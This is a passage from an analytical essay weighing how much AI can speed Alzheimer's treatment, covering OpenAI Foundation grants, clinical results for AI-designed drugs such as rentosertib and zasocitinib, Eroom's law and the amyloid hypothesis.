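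Trefethen is not certain about this. Someone he respects highly told him that he was much too conservative and that safety would be less of a problem than he feared. He also thinks AI could help with tasks such as modelling how the liver breaks down a drug or how two drugs interact. Regulators could approve a preventive drug after a shorter trial and keep monitoring the people who take it. Early users would then take on more of the risk. A government might reasonably accept that for a disease this common, but AI would have little to do with the decision.

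### From a working drug to a treated patient

The cost of making a safe and effective drug depends on its type. Chemists can produce the active ingredient of an ordinary pill for pennies, and Trefethen regards that problem as solved. But after 50 years of improvements, manufacturers still cannot make antibodies, such as lecanemab and donanemab, for less than $10 a gram, which is too expensive for some uses that would save lives in poor countries. Dattani is more optimistic and wonders whether a large public effort could make antibodies much cheaper, as another did for genome sequencing, whose cost fell from millions of dollars per person to under a thousand. Trefethen agrees that it might, but expects the savings to come from building factories and improving them over many years.

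Delivering a treatment costs money even if the drug is free. Trefethen estimates that a PET scan costs about $5,000, so one scan for each of the 57 million people with dementia would cost about $285 billion. Blood tests should reduce the need for scans, but treatments with regular infusions and monitoring will still need clinics and trained staff. Trefethen thinks the world could afford many such treatments only if its economy grew considerably. A safe combination of cheap pills would avoid most of these costs, and he has some hope that AI could find one.

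Someone also has to pay to prove that the pill works. Some researchers are studying lithium orotate, a cheap supplement, as a way to delay or prevent Alzheimer's. A Phase 3 trial would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and no company could recover the money, because anyone can sell lithium. Companies with a patented drug have a chance to recover it, though long trials use up years of the patent. Trefethen says that AI could recommend better incentives, but economists have already recommended several. More generally, he says that millions of AI scientists would reach some conclusions that people already know and have not acted on.

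Patients must also want the drug. Some parents refuse measles vaccines even though the vaccines work extremely well. Trefethen calls trust the biggest wild card, because chatbots may give people better medical advice than their friends do, while fake images and automated accounts make people doubt everything they read. Trust matters especially for a preventive drug, which people must agree to take while they feel well.

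Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, many of them far from a clinic, even though doctors have had a cheap cure, artemisinin, for decades. Problems with delivery would not delay the invention of a cure for Alzheimer's, but they matter for Amodei's prediction that the disease would be a relic of the past, because almost everyone at risk would have to receive the cure.

### Why mathematics moved faster

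In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics, some of which had been open for generations. Drug companies use AI too, but medicine has had no comparable success. Much of the difference comes from how people check answers. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from the previous ones. The check is inexpensive and usually quick, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches, discard those that fail and learn from those that succeed.

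Testing a drug that fails can take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If the 192 registered Alzheimer's trials last two to three years on average, the field gets between 64 and 96 results a year. Many of those are ambiguous, because patients vary and a small benefit can look like chance. Unlike a mathematical proof, which is correct for everyone, a drug can help one patient and harm another.

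Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a similar divide within AI research, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, gives the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but failed in use.

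Some parts of drug development do resemble mathematics. A laboratory can find out within days whether a molecule sticks to its target, so AI can improve quickly at designing molecules that do. But sticking to the target is a poor predictor of whether a patient's memory will last longer. If a blood test or simulation could reliably predict that, checking an Alzheimer's drug would be much more like checking a proof, and the sceptics' argument from trials would be much weaker, though researchers would still have to establish long-term safety.

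Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials are the bottleneck but object to ending the discussion there. They want researchers to ask what prevents companies from testing drugs in simulation and how regulators should change. Trefethen reached a similar position from the sceptical side. He ended the podcast by urging people to start work in 2025 on the problems of money, manufacturing and delivery, without waiting for AI to recommend it. He now writes for the foundation attached to OpenAI, and in *AI for Alzheimer’s* he announced more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions, partly to generate the data that AI lacks.

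## The view that AI could help greatly if other things are built alongside it

Trefethen denied in one essay that AI would suddenly lead to an Alzheimer's cure, but the same series includes his essay *AI could help lead to an Alzheimer's cure*. The two claims are compatible because AI could make research far more productive and still not deliver a cure until somebody pays for the data and trials it depends on. Economists call two things complements when each is worth more alongside the other. Complementary investment here means the spending on data, trials, manufacturing or health systems without which better AI does not improve health.

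Better drug candidates are worth more when researchers can test more of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers can run ten trials in a decade, each with a 1% chance of producing a cure, so they can expect 0.1 cures. If AI doubles the chance, they can expect 0.2. If funders pay for thirty trials and AI adds nothing, they can expect 0.3. With both changes they can expect 0.6, a gain of 0.5, whereas the gains from each change alone add up to only 0.3.

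The arithmetic would be less neat for real trials, but the three views amount to different guesses about these numbers. Amodei expects AI to raise the chance of success so much that a few trials would be enough. The sceptics doubt the chance will rise much while so much data is missing. People in the middle expect a useful improvement and want to start funding the other necessary work now.

Trefethen's hope rests largely on what happened with proteins. He said on his podcast with Dattani that AI may bring "discontinuous" progress to parts of science, meaning sudden jumps after years of slow gains. Before its jump, protein prediction had the advantage of a public archive of structures and of CASP, a regular contest in which teams predict structures that the organisers have not yet revealed. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, treat this as a model for other problems.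 They note that AI has recently added to mathematics without new data, but they expect many remaining breakthroughs in medicine to need new observations as well as better models.

### The OpenAI Foundation's programme

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that governs the company OpenAI. In March 2026, OpenAI named Alzheimer's as one of the foundation's first areas of work. In April, Trefethen announced grants worth more than $100 million for five kinds of work. The death rate from Alzheimer's has risen slightly since 1960, according to the foundation's figures in Local News Matters (2026). Trefethen calls the disease a clear test of whether AI can change what is possible in human health, but he warns that some of the experiments will fail.

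The largest scientific ambition is a causal map of the disease. Scientists have linked hundreds of genes and many environmental factors to Alzheimer's but do not know how these combine to cause it. If many combinations disturb the same few processes in the brain, a drug that acts on one of those processes might help patients whose disease began in different ways. The plan in Arc Institute's *Arc's Alzheimer’s Disease Initiative* starts with organoids, small three-dimensional clusters of living human brain cells. Researchers alter the cells' genes, provoke immune responses or change their metabolism, and measure the effects.

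Two hundred risk factors form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three, too many for anyone to test them all this way. An AI model therefore learns from the combinations researchers have tried, predicts the results of others and helps choose the next experiments. Arc's scientists then check in the laboratory whether acting on a suggested target makes diseased cells healthy again.

The model needs these experiments because patients' records seldom show what causes what. Dattani explains that an experimenter can change one thing, hold the rest steady and create conditions that never occur naturally. But an organoid has not lived for seventy years and has no body around it, so a target that looks right in a dish could still fail in a patient.

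Another part of the money goes to drug design. A design model proposes new proteins shaped to fit a chosen target, so chemists have fewer to make and test. David Baker, a Nobel laureate who directs the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, says his team has already designed molecules that attach to, alter or break down important Alzheimer's targets. Trefethen believes molecules designed with AI will succeed more often, but says researchers must test them in cells, tissues and animals to find out.

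There are reasons for caution about protein design. The biologist Claus Wilke, whom Dattani quotes on the podcast, remembers papers from the 2000s giving the impression that Baker's earlier software had solved several problems in the field. Twenty years later, researchers are still working on all of them. Newer tools are much better, but tau is normally a disordered protein, with no fixed shape to fit, and a guest in Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* accepts that BindCraft, one of the best of these tools, may struggle with such proteins.

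A designed protein must also get into the brain, and most proteins are too large to cross from the blood. Trefethen's former colleagues at Open Philanthropy looked into funding a gel that people would apply inside the nose. He thinks the gel might deliver hundreds of times the usual dose, but somebody would have to develop and test it too.

The programme also pays for open data. EvE Bio, a nonprofit, uses laboratory machines to measure how drugs act on many targets. A model trained on the results could predict how a drug acts on a target when nobody has measured that pair, and suggest new uses for old drugs. Other grants will extend studies that follow people for years, and may help open data that biotech companies have kept private. AI cannot do much of this work, since it consists of running machines, keeping in touch with volunteers and negotiating with companies.

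Some of the most useful facts are not in any database. Dattani describes a cluster of the nerve disease ALS in a small Alpine town. Researchers interviewed patients and their families in detail and found that all 13 patients had eaten a type of poisonous wild mushroom, while no one in the healthy comparison group had. The finding needs confirmation, but no AI could have made it before researchers collected this information.

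The foundation is working with the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) on biomarkers. A blood sample contains thousands of proteins, and Trefethen thinks AI will be better than people at finding combinations that signal disease. Researchers would then have to test each combination in new patients and find out whether changing it changes the disease. Clinics also have to collect the samples, but this doesn't always require a new trial. Trefethen points to a recent heart disease trial whose researchers also measured Alzheimer's biomarkers. Other researchers could do the same and get dementia data from trials that someone else has already paid for.

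The remaining grants are for treatments whose patents have expired, such as lithium orotate and a shingles vaccine. The evidence for these is suggestive, but companies have little reason to pay for trials. AI could look for further hints in anonymised medical records and in what patients report online, but it contributes little to the trial, which accounts for most of the cost. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reported that Bruce Yankner, a Harvard geneticist, was already planning a lithium trial with two Boston hospitals in January while two of his large federal grants were running out.

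Gizmodo sees the programme as a reminder that cures come from years of work by scientists, clinicians and patients, and that OpenAI's money will mostly pay people to do their jobs. That is fair, though AI plays a much bigger part in the causal map than in a lithium trial.

None of the plan's five parts covers manufacturing, getting a drug to patients or public trust, all of which Trefethen listed as obstacles in 2025. The foundation wants to test off-patent treatments and use biomarkers to improve how trials are run, but much of what slows a trial is practical. Teslo's examples are recruiting 1,000 patients at ten sites, satisfying unclear rules, and shipping vials that must stay cold. Of the five parts, the biomarker work has the best chance of shortening trials. The other four would mainly produce better drug candidates or test more of them.

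### What the foundation has added since April

Eight months is a short time for laboratory work of this kind. The foundation's main addition since April is a second programme, which Mahajan and Trefethen announced in September. It provides more than $125 million for public datasets on many diseases, and two of its projects could help with Alzheimer's.

OpenADMET will collect data on how the body absorbs small molecules and where in the body they go, and will run contests in which entrants predict this for new molecules. Since an Alzheimer's drug usually has to reach the brain, good predictions would let chemists drop many unsuitable molecules before animal tests.

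CTD Commons will try to acquire and publish the files that companies compile for regulators on drugs that later failed. A file can include animal safety results, manufacturing details and letters from the FDA, little of which appears in journals. Companies abandoned more than 200 Alzheimer's compounds between 2002 and 2012, so there should be plenty to learn from. The organisers do not yet know how many files companies will hand over.

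A third project will make data for personalised cancer vaccines. The University of North Carolina's cancer centre will receive $40 million for it, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant* (2026). That is nearly a third of the announced total.

The two programmes total about $225 million, roughly what a single large Phase 3 trial in Alzheimer's can cost. That would pay for a lot of laboratory work and perhaps some trials of cheap drugs, but not for taking several new drugs through to approval. Trefethen describes the grants as a first step and expects to make more.

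Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, think AI needs a much larger complement. They argue that the world economy is too small to support transformative new medicine, and that this holds back progress more than medical research does. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work across the economy, so the argument favours their business. It also resembles Trefethen's view that the world will need more growth to afford expensive treatments for everyone. But it is a weaker explanation for the lack of an Alzheimer's cure, because the world could easily afford a few more trials of cheap drugs today, and nobody has enough reason to pay for them.

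### The Alzheimer's Insights AI Prize

Other funders believe researchers already have more data than they can use. The Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative, a coalition of charities, companies and public bodies, launched the Alzheimer's Insights AI Prize in August 2025 with backing from Bill Gates. It offered $1 million for the best use of agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. More than 180 teams entered. In March 2026 the judges chose two winners and gave each $1 million, according to *Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative Doubles $1M Prize Competition for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026).

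Biomni-AD, from Stanford and the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, is an AI research assistant. It can plan and run analyses that combine genetic data, biomarkers and clinical records, and it completes tasks in minutes that normally take researchers much longer. The other winner, the company Prima Mente, built PARTHENON, a platform with computer models of neurons and two other kinds of brain cell. Scientists can test ideas on these models before using real cells. The organisers say the platform cuts weeks of work to minutes.

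These savings apply to only part of a project. If a laboratory spends eight weeks of a year-long study on analysis, instant analysis would shorten the study by about 15%. The benefit would be larger if the tools helped scientists choose better experiments, but that is harder to forecast. *Towards an AI biomedical scientist* (2025), a review of such tools in Alzheimer's research, gives a range from modest gains on particular tasks to work that goes several times as fast.

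Researchers anywhere can use the winning tools for free on the initiative's data platform, AD Workbench. The initiative also invited all ten semifinalists to join groups in which AI developers and Alzheimer's scientists develop and check the tools together. One losing finalist, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Fingerprint project, has since become General Biology and is moving into drug discovery, according to the Picower Institute's *Engineering precision prevention*.

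C-BRAIN, a group of 18 institutions that started in November 2025, is building similar tools with the chip maker NVIDIA. In *How AI Is Changing the Pace of Discovery*, written for NVIDIA, Costa (2026) says the field has too much data and too few experts to make sense of it. Mahajan and Trefethen want more data. Both can be right, because the field has many scans and genetic records but few experiments that show what causes the disease. But if the main problem is unread data rather than missing data, tools like Biomni-AD should within a few years produce findings that hold up, without much other investment.

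### How to tell whether AI made the difference

If one of the OpenAI Foundation's grants led to a good treatment in 2035, AI companies would probably claim some of the credit, but the money might have achieved the same result without AI. Lithium orotate is the clearest case. Its promise comes from experiments in mice, and it still needs a large trial. If a trial showed that it worked, the grant would have been an excellent use of money, but its success would be almost no evidence about AI.

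A fairer test gives different methods the same data. In CASP, which did this for proteins, AlphaFold 2 beat the other teams by a wide margin although they could use the same archive, so the archive alone had not solved the problem. OpenADMET's contests could settle the same question for drug molecules. If simple statistical methods do as well as the newest AI on the new data, the improvement came from the data. Arc could run a similar test by letting AI choose half its experiments and experts the other half, then counting how many of each group's targets are later confirmed.

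Another test is what AI can do with old data and no new investment. The University of Cambridge's *AI can accelerate search for more effective Alzheimer's medicines* describes how scientists used an AI model to reassess a finished Alzheimer's trial. The model sorted patients by how fast they were likely to get worse. Among those with early, slowly progressing disease, the drug had slowed cognitive decline by 46%. So AI can add to the findings of a finished trial at a small fraction of the trial's cost. But when researchers divide patients into groups after a trial, one group sometimes does well by chance, and only a new trial in such patients can rule that out.

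In the invented example of ten and thirty trials, 0.2 of the 0.5 gain appears only when AI improves and the number of trials also rises, so that part cannot be credited to either one alone. A funder can still ask what another $100 million would add, given the AI that already exists.

Funding for Alzheimer's research has also grown without much use of AI. Costa points out that annual Alzheimer's funding from the US National Institutes of Health has risen sevenfold in 15 years, to $3.9 billion, without producing a cure. This is weaker evidence against spending than it looks, because a drug that entered trials halfway through that period could still be in them. The $100 million in new grants is less than 3% of one year's federal funding, so if it changes the field, the reason will have to be the AI or a good choice of neglected projects, not the amount of money.

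## Do drugs designed with AI do better in patients?

So far, drugs designed with AI have passed the first human trials more often than other drugs, but have done about as well as usual in the trials that look for a benefit. The FDA had approved none of them as of 18 November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, and is not due to decide on the candidate closest to approval until March 2027. Some writers count a drug as designed with AI only if a program generated the molecule, while others include old drugs that a program matched to a new disease.

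### What AI does before the first trial

AI can help choose a target, design a molecule that acts on it, and predict whether that molecule will be harmful. Alex Zhavoronkov, who founded Insilico Medicine in 2014, used AI for all three in making rentosertib. This is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs.

Insilico began with PandaOmics, a program that searches data on which genes are active and which proteins are present in tissue. Saintsing writes in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that the program picked out TNIK, a protein that appeared to play a part in scarring (fibrosis) in several organs. One of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

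A second program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules that might block TNIK. Scientists had worked out the structure of one region of the protein, and the program proposed molecules that would bond to a particular spot there and fill a deep pocket, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Other companies use AI to choose among molecules. Nimbus Therapeutics found the psoriasis pill zasocitinib by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with machine learning and physics simulations. The common alternative is to test large collections of compounds in the laboratory, where only about 2.5% show the desired effect, according to *AI-Driven Drug Discovery*.

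Programs that predict toxicity are trained on data from compounds that laboratories have already tested, and they let chemists discard a risky molecule before anyone makes it. Chemistry42 has a safety filter of this kind, but it did not remove every problem. Liver damage was one of the most common reasons patients stopped taking rentosertib.

In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico says it now takes an average of 13 months to get from the start of a project to a molecule worth developing, 17 to 35 months less than the industry's two and a half to four years. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives a similar figure of 12 to 18 months for 22 candidates, but those are Insilico's projects too. The industry average may also include harder projects. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that finding the molecule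 for rentosertib took 18 months, and that the first tests in people were complete 30 months after the search for a target began. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* gives four to five years as the usual time for the same discovery work.

Savings of this size would be useful, but developing an Alzheimer's drug takes more than thirteen years, and trials take up most of that time.

### The first count, in 2024

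Jayatunga and colleagues were the first to study systematically how drugs developed with AI do in people. According to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, they searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. The count included molecules, antibodies and vaccines that AI had discovered, old drugs that AI had matched to new uses, and compounds aimed at a target that AI had found. About half of the studies were in cancer.

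Of the 24 compounds with Phase 1 results, 21 had succeeded, or about 87%, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65%. Only ten compounds had Phase 2 results, and four of those had succeeded.

The Phase 1 result is unlikely to be luck. If each compound had a 65% chance of passing, at the top of the historical range, 21 or more out of 24 would pass only about once in 75 attempts. The Phase 2 result, four successes out of ten, is much weaker evidence. Ten ordinary drugs, each with the 28% chance that Chancellor found across the industry, would do at least that well about 30% of the time. The true Phase 2 success rate for AI-designed drugs could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

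Even so, writers have drawn firm conclusions from those four successes. BioSpace notes that a 40% success rate is above the current industry average of 29%, while ProMarket treats it as ordinary. The ten results cannot settle whether drugs designed with AI do better. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* adds that the sample was not random, so the companies in it may differ from the rest of the industry in ways unrelated to AI.

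### The newest count

IQVIA published a more careful comparison in 2026 (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*). Its researchers looked only at small and young companies. They checked that each AI programme had really used AI, then compared those programmes with others at companies of similar size. Over the most recent three years, 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase 1, well above the rate for the others. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well. Too few drugs have finished Phase 3 for a comparison.

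Roland argues that the Phase 2 result is more encouraging than it looks, because if AI were only helping weak drugs through Phase 1, more of them would fail in Phase 2, and that has not happened. This is a good argument, but the number of programmes is small, and companies built around AI may choose different diseases or have different investors.

The gain for patients would still be moderate. If 75% of drugs passed Phase 1 and Chancellor's figures held for every later step, 106 of every 1,000 drugs would reach the market instead of 67. But companies would still need about seven drugs in Phase 2, where the slow and expensive trials begin, for each one approved. The effect has not yet appeared across the industry. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025.

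### Why passing Phase 1 says little about benefit

Phase 1 mainly shows whether people tolerate a drug and how their bodies absorb and clear it. These depend mostly on the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the drug's target helps patients, which depends on the disease. A safe, well-absorbed pill aimed at the wrong protein will pass Phase 1 and then fail Phase 2.

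PitchBook, a data firm quoted by BioSpace, suggests that the better Phase 1 results may come from better choice of targets. Better targets could make drugs safer, since blocking some proteins is harmful. But Phase 1 results can't show that the targets matter in the disease, because most Phase 1 volunteers are healthy.

The choice of projects may also explain some of the Phase 1 advantage. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, with chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. IQVIA's breakdown fits this. The largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. A smaller group used it to find the target, and a handful did both.

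A promising start has not guaranteed success for drugs designed with AI. DSP-1181, which Exscientia developed with Sumitomo for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020, according to IntuitionLabs. It looked safe in Phase 1, but its developers dropped it, possibly for commercial reasons (*Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* lists several common ones). *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 and Recursion's REC-994 did not work well enough in patients.

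The failure closest to Alzheimer's was VRG50635, a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found with AI. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that it never got beyond an early trial. AI has not removed the risk of serious harm either. Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs by computer, stopped work on SGR-2921 in August 2025 after the treatment caused two deaths. This handful of failures shows that AI-designed drugs fail for the same reasons as others, but not that AI makes drugs worse, since more than nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail.

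### Rentosertib's trial in lung fibrosis

Rentosertib has the most interesting results so far, because AI supplied both the target and the molecule. Insilico's Phase 2a trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2025, enrolled 71 patients in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to 12 weeks of placebo (17 patients) or one of three doses of the drug (18 patients each): 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what.

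The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. This amount falls as scarring spreads. Patients on 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 ml, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 ml.

Both averages are very uncertain because the groups were so small. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo group. By a rough calculation from these figures, the difference between the groups was about 119 ml, with an interval from about −11 to 249 ml. The trial therefore suggests a benefit but doesn't rule out that there was none.

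The safety results were less encouraging. Seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on the placebo. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, although coughing improved at that dose. With so few patients, the apparent harms and benefits could both be due to chance.

Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who was not involved in the study, told Saintsing that he was cautiously optimistic about TNIK but unsure about the drug. Patients already taking one of the two older treatments got no extra benefit from adding rentosertib, and he wanted to know why. He also noted that Insilico had used the field's standard data and laboratory models, which he said had produced no new treatment in 14 years. A new treatment, nerandomilast, has since been approved, according to *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic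 Pulmonary Fibrosis*, so rentosertib will have to compete with three drugs. Cruwys expects the two older ones to get cheaper as their patents expire.

Other experimental drugs for the disease have looked good at this stage. *ERS Congress 2025* reports that patients taking buloxibutid gained 23 ml over 36 weeks, while the comparison group lost 114 ml. Cruwys says most earlier drugs that failed did so in later trials. Rentosertib has only just reached those trials. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced its Phase 3 trial in July, and the first patient received a dose in September. About 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take the drug or a placebo for a year, with the main results expected in October 2029.

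AI shortened the work on rentosertib before it entered Phase 1 in 2021. If all goes well and regulators approve it around 2030, trials and review will have taken about nine years, close to the usual pace.

### The drugs nearest to approval

Two other drugs are at least as far along as rentosertib. None of the three is for a brain disease.

| Drug and company | Disease | What AI did | Stage in late 2026 | Next milestone |
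|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Plaque psoriasis | Helped sort more than 13,000 compounds against a known target | FDA review | Decision in mid-March 2027 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Helped an antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body | Two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each | Main results in late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Chose the target and generated the molecule | Phase 3 trial of about 320 people | Main results in October 2029 |

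Zasocitinib has by far the strongest evidence. In two Phase 3 trials, 69 to 71% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo. The FDA has given the drug a priority review and is due to decide in mid-March, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

A separate Phase 3 trial is more informative about design, because it compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, an older pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, credits the difference to how selectively the newer drug acts on TYK2 and how long its effect lasts. She led the trial, so she is not a neutral judge, but the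 gap is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that a better molecule against the same target can help patients much more.

It is less clear how much of this to credit to AI. Nimbus relied heavily on physics simulations to identify the compound in 2020. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, does not accept the label of first AI-approved drug. Zasocitinib also had an advantage that an Alzheimer's drug would lack, because deucravacitinib had already shown that blocking TYK2 clears skin. Alzheimer's researchers are still arguing about which targets matter, including those that AI has suggested. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, headlines will probably call it the first AI-designed drug. The approval would be good evidence that computers can improve a molecule, but almost no evidence about whether AI can find the right target.

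### Cheaper candidates and Eroom's law

Earlier technologies also made candidate drugs much easier to produce. During the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry, a way of making many related molecules at once, let each chemist produce perhaps 800 times as many as before. Robots then tested these molecules against targets faster and more cheaply than people could. Yet the cost of each approved drug kept rising. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues estimated that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a trend they named Eroom's law.

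They gave several explanations. A new drug has to improve on the good drugs that already exist, many of which are now cheap. Regulators had become more cautious, and companies had hired and spent too freely. Companies had also relied too heavily on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, when molecules that succeeded in those tests often failed in patients.

In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley quantified the last of these problems by modelling drug discovery as a search for rare successes, using laboratory tests that correlate imperfectly with results in patients. In their model, raising that correlation by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds. If they are right, AI that makes laboratory results even slightly more predictive could be far more useful than AI that only supplies more molecules, which would repeat the experience of the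 1990s.

Optimists can reply that the long decline described by Eroom's law stopped around 2010, according to a 2020 paper that Scannell co-wrote, partly because companies had better information about which targets matter, including evidence from human genetics. Jayatunga's team thinks AI might extend that improvement, and Jayanth points out in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* that many companies and universities now use AI to understand what drives disease and to choose targets.

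Their best argument is that the record is out of date. Drugs take so long to test that the current results mostly reflect the AI of 2020 or 2021, and today's systems are far more capable. Amodei's forecast is about a still more capable system that plans and directs the research itself, so an older design program's failure is weak evidence against it. But no one has shown that newer systems choose better targets. If an Alzheimer's drug that AI designed this year entered Phase 1 in December 2026 and each trial took the typical time, it would finish Phase 2 around May 2030.

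Diseases that respond to treatment faster than Alzheimer's could provide evidence sooner. The most useful figure would be the Phase 2 success rate of drugs whose targets AI chose, counted separately from drugs for which AI only designed the molecule. If AI doubled the usual rate from 28% to 56%, about two dozen Phase 2 results would probably be enough to show it.

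## Is the biology of Alzheimer's known well enough to act on?

Alzheimer's researchers have a good candidate drug target, amyloid, but none as well established as the protein that zasocitinib blocks in psoriasis. The genetic evidence that amyloid can start the disease is very strong. Two antibodies that clear it slow patients' decline by 22 to 35%, depending on the drug and the patients, but nobody has shown that clearing it stops the disease.

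Researchers disagree about why amyloid drugs haven't worked better. Some think doctors give them a decade or more too late, in which case researchers already know enough biology and mostly need time to test earlier treatment. Others think amyloid is the wrong target. If this second group is right, AI that designs better amyloid antibodies would add little, and AI that finds other targets would help much more.

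### Why many researchers blame amyloid

John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the amyloid hypothesis in 1992. They argued that a build-up of amyloid in the brain starts Alzheimer's and leads to the other damage. Most supporters of the hypothesis now think that amyloid makes tau tangles spread and that the tangles then kill nerve cells.

David Schneider-Joseph argues for this version in his 2025 essay *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis*. He is an engineer who worked at SpaceX and Google and now works in AI safety, and he spent six months reading the Alzheimer's literature before writing the essay.

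His best evidence is genetic. The body makes amyloid from a larger protein, and the gene for that protein, APP, is on chromosome 21. People with Down syndrome have three copies of this chromosome instead of two, so they make too much amyloid. About 15% have Alzheimer's by 40 and two-thirds by 60. Down syndrome alone doesn't show that APP is responsible, because chromosome 21 carries many other genes, but dozens of mutations in APP itself also cause Alzheimer's at an unusually young age. Mutations in PSEN1 and PSEN2, the genes for the enzyme that cuts amyloid out of the larger protein, do the same. ApoE4, the most common genetic risk factor, seems to make the brain worse at clearing amyloid.

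Genes are better evidence about what causes Alzheimer's than most measurements in patients, because people have their genes from conception. If patients have more amyloid than healthy people, the disease could have caused the difference, but it could not have caused a mutation they were born with.

The mutations account for only about 1% of cases, so the common form could in principle be a different disease. Schneider-Joseph thinks this unlikely because the two forms look similar. Amyloid first appears in the same brain networks in both. Tau spreads from the same region and misfolds into the same shape, although it takes at least seven other shapes in other brain diseases. Some evidence also comes from a medical accident. Doctors once treated growth hormone deficiency with hormone taken from the glands of dead people, and a few recipients developed Alzheimer's young, probably because some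 batches contained amyloid.

Critics point out that the amount of amyloid in the brain is a poor guide to how impaired a person is. Schneider-Joseph replies that the amyloid hypothesis predicts this, since tau does the damage and appears years later. He cites a study showing that amyloid does predict tau. Amyloid scans are measured in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is typical of healthy young adults and 100 of people with Alzheimer's dementia. In people with normal cognition, the study found that each extra 10 centiloids multiplies the chance that a scan will find abnormal tau within five years by about 2.7.

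He also argues that so many drugs helped mice and failed in people because the mice had a different illness. Scientists bred the early mice to make far more amyloid than any patient does, and mice do not naturally develop tau tangles. He says the worst case of fraud concerned particular variants of amyloid and affected very few of the hundreds of papers in his notes.

I find the genetic argument hard to answer as far as it goes.

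The evidence shows that too much amyloid can start Alzheimer's, but not that removing amyloid decades later will stop it. A disease can continue after its cause is removed, as lung cancer does when a patient quits smoking.

### What happened when drugs cleared it

Four early antibodies, bapineuzumab, crenezumab, solanezumab and gantenerumab, failed in Phase 3. Schneider-Joseph notes that they also cleared plaques poorly, so their failure is weak evidence on whether clearing plaques helps. Aducanumab cleared them better, but its two Phase 3 trials had conflicting results. By his averages, it slowed decline by 22% in one trial, while patients taking it in the other did 2% worse than those on placebo.

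The lecanemab trial, CLARITY AD, had a clearer result. Researchers randomly assigned 1,795 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia to an infusion of lecanemab or a placebo every two weeks. According to *Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapies for Alzheimer's Disease*, scores on the 18-point CDR-SB scale worsened by 1.21 points in 18 months on the drug and by 1.66 on the placebo. That is 27% less decline on the drug, and the difference of 0.45 points (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67) is very unlikely to be due to chance. Lecanemab also lowered amyloid by 59 centiloids relative to the placebo.

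Lecanemab also caused harm. Scans showed brain swelling in 12.5% of treated patients and 1.7% of the others, and small bleeds in 17% of treated patients and 8.7% of the others. The swelling caused symptoms in 2.8% of all treated patients.

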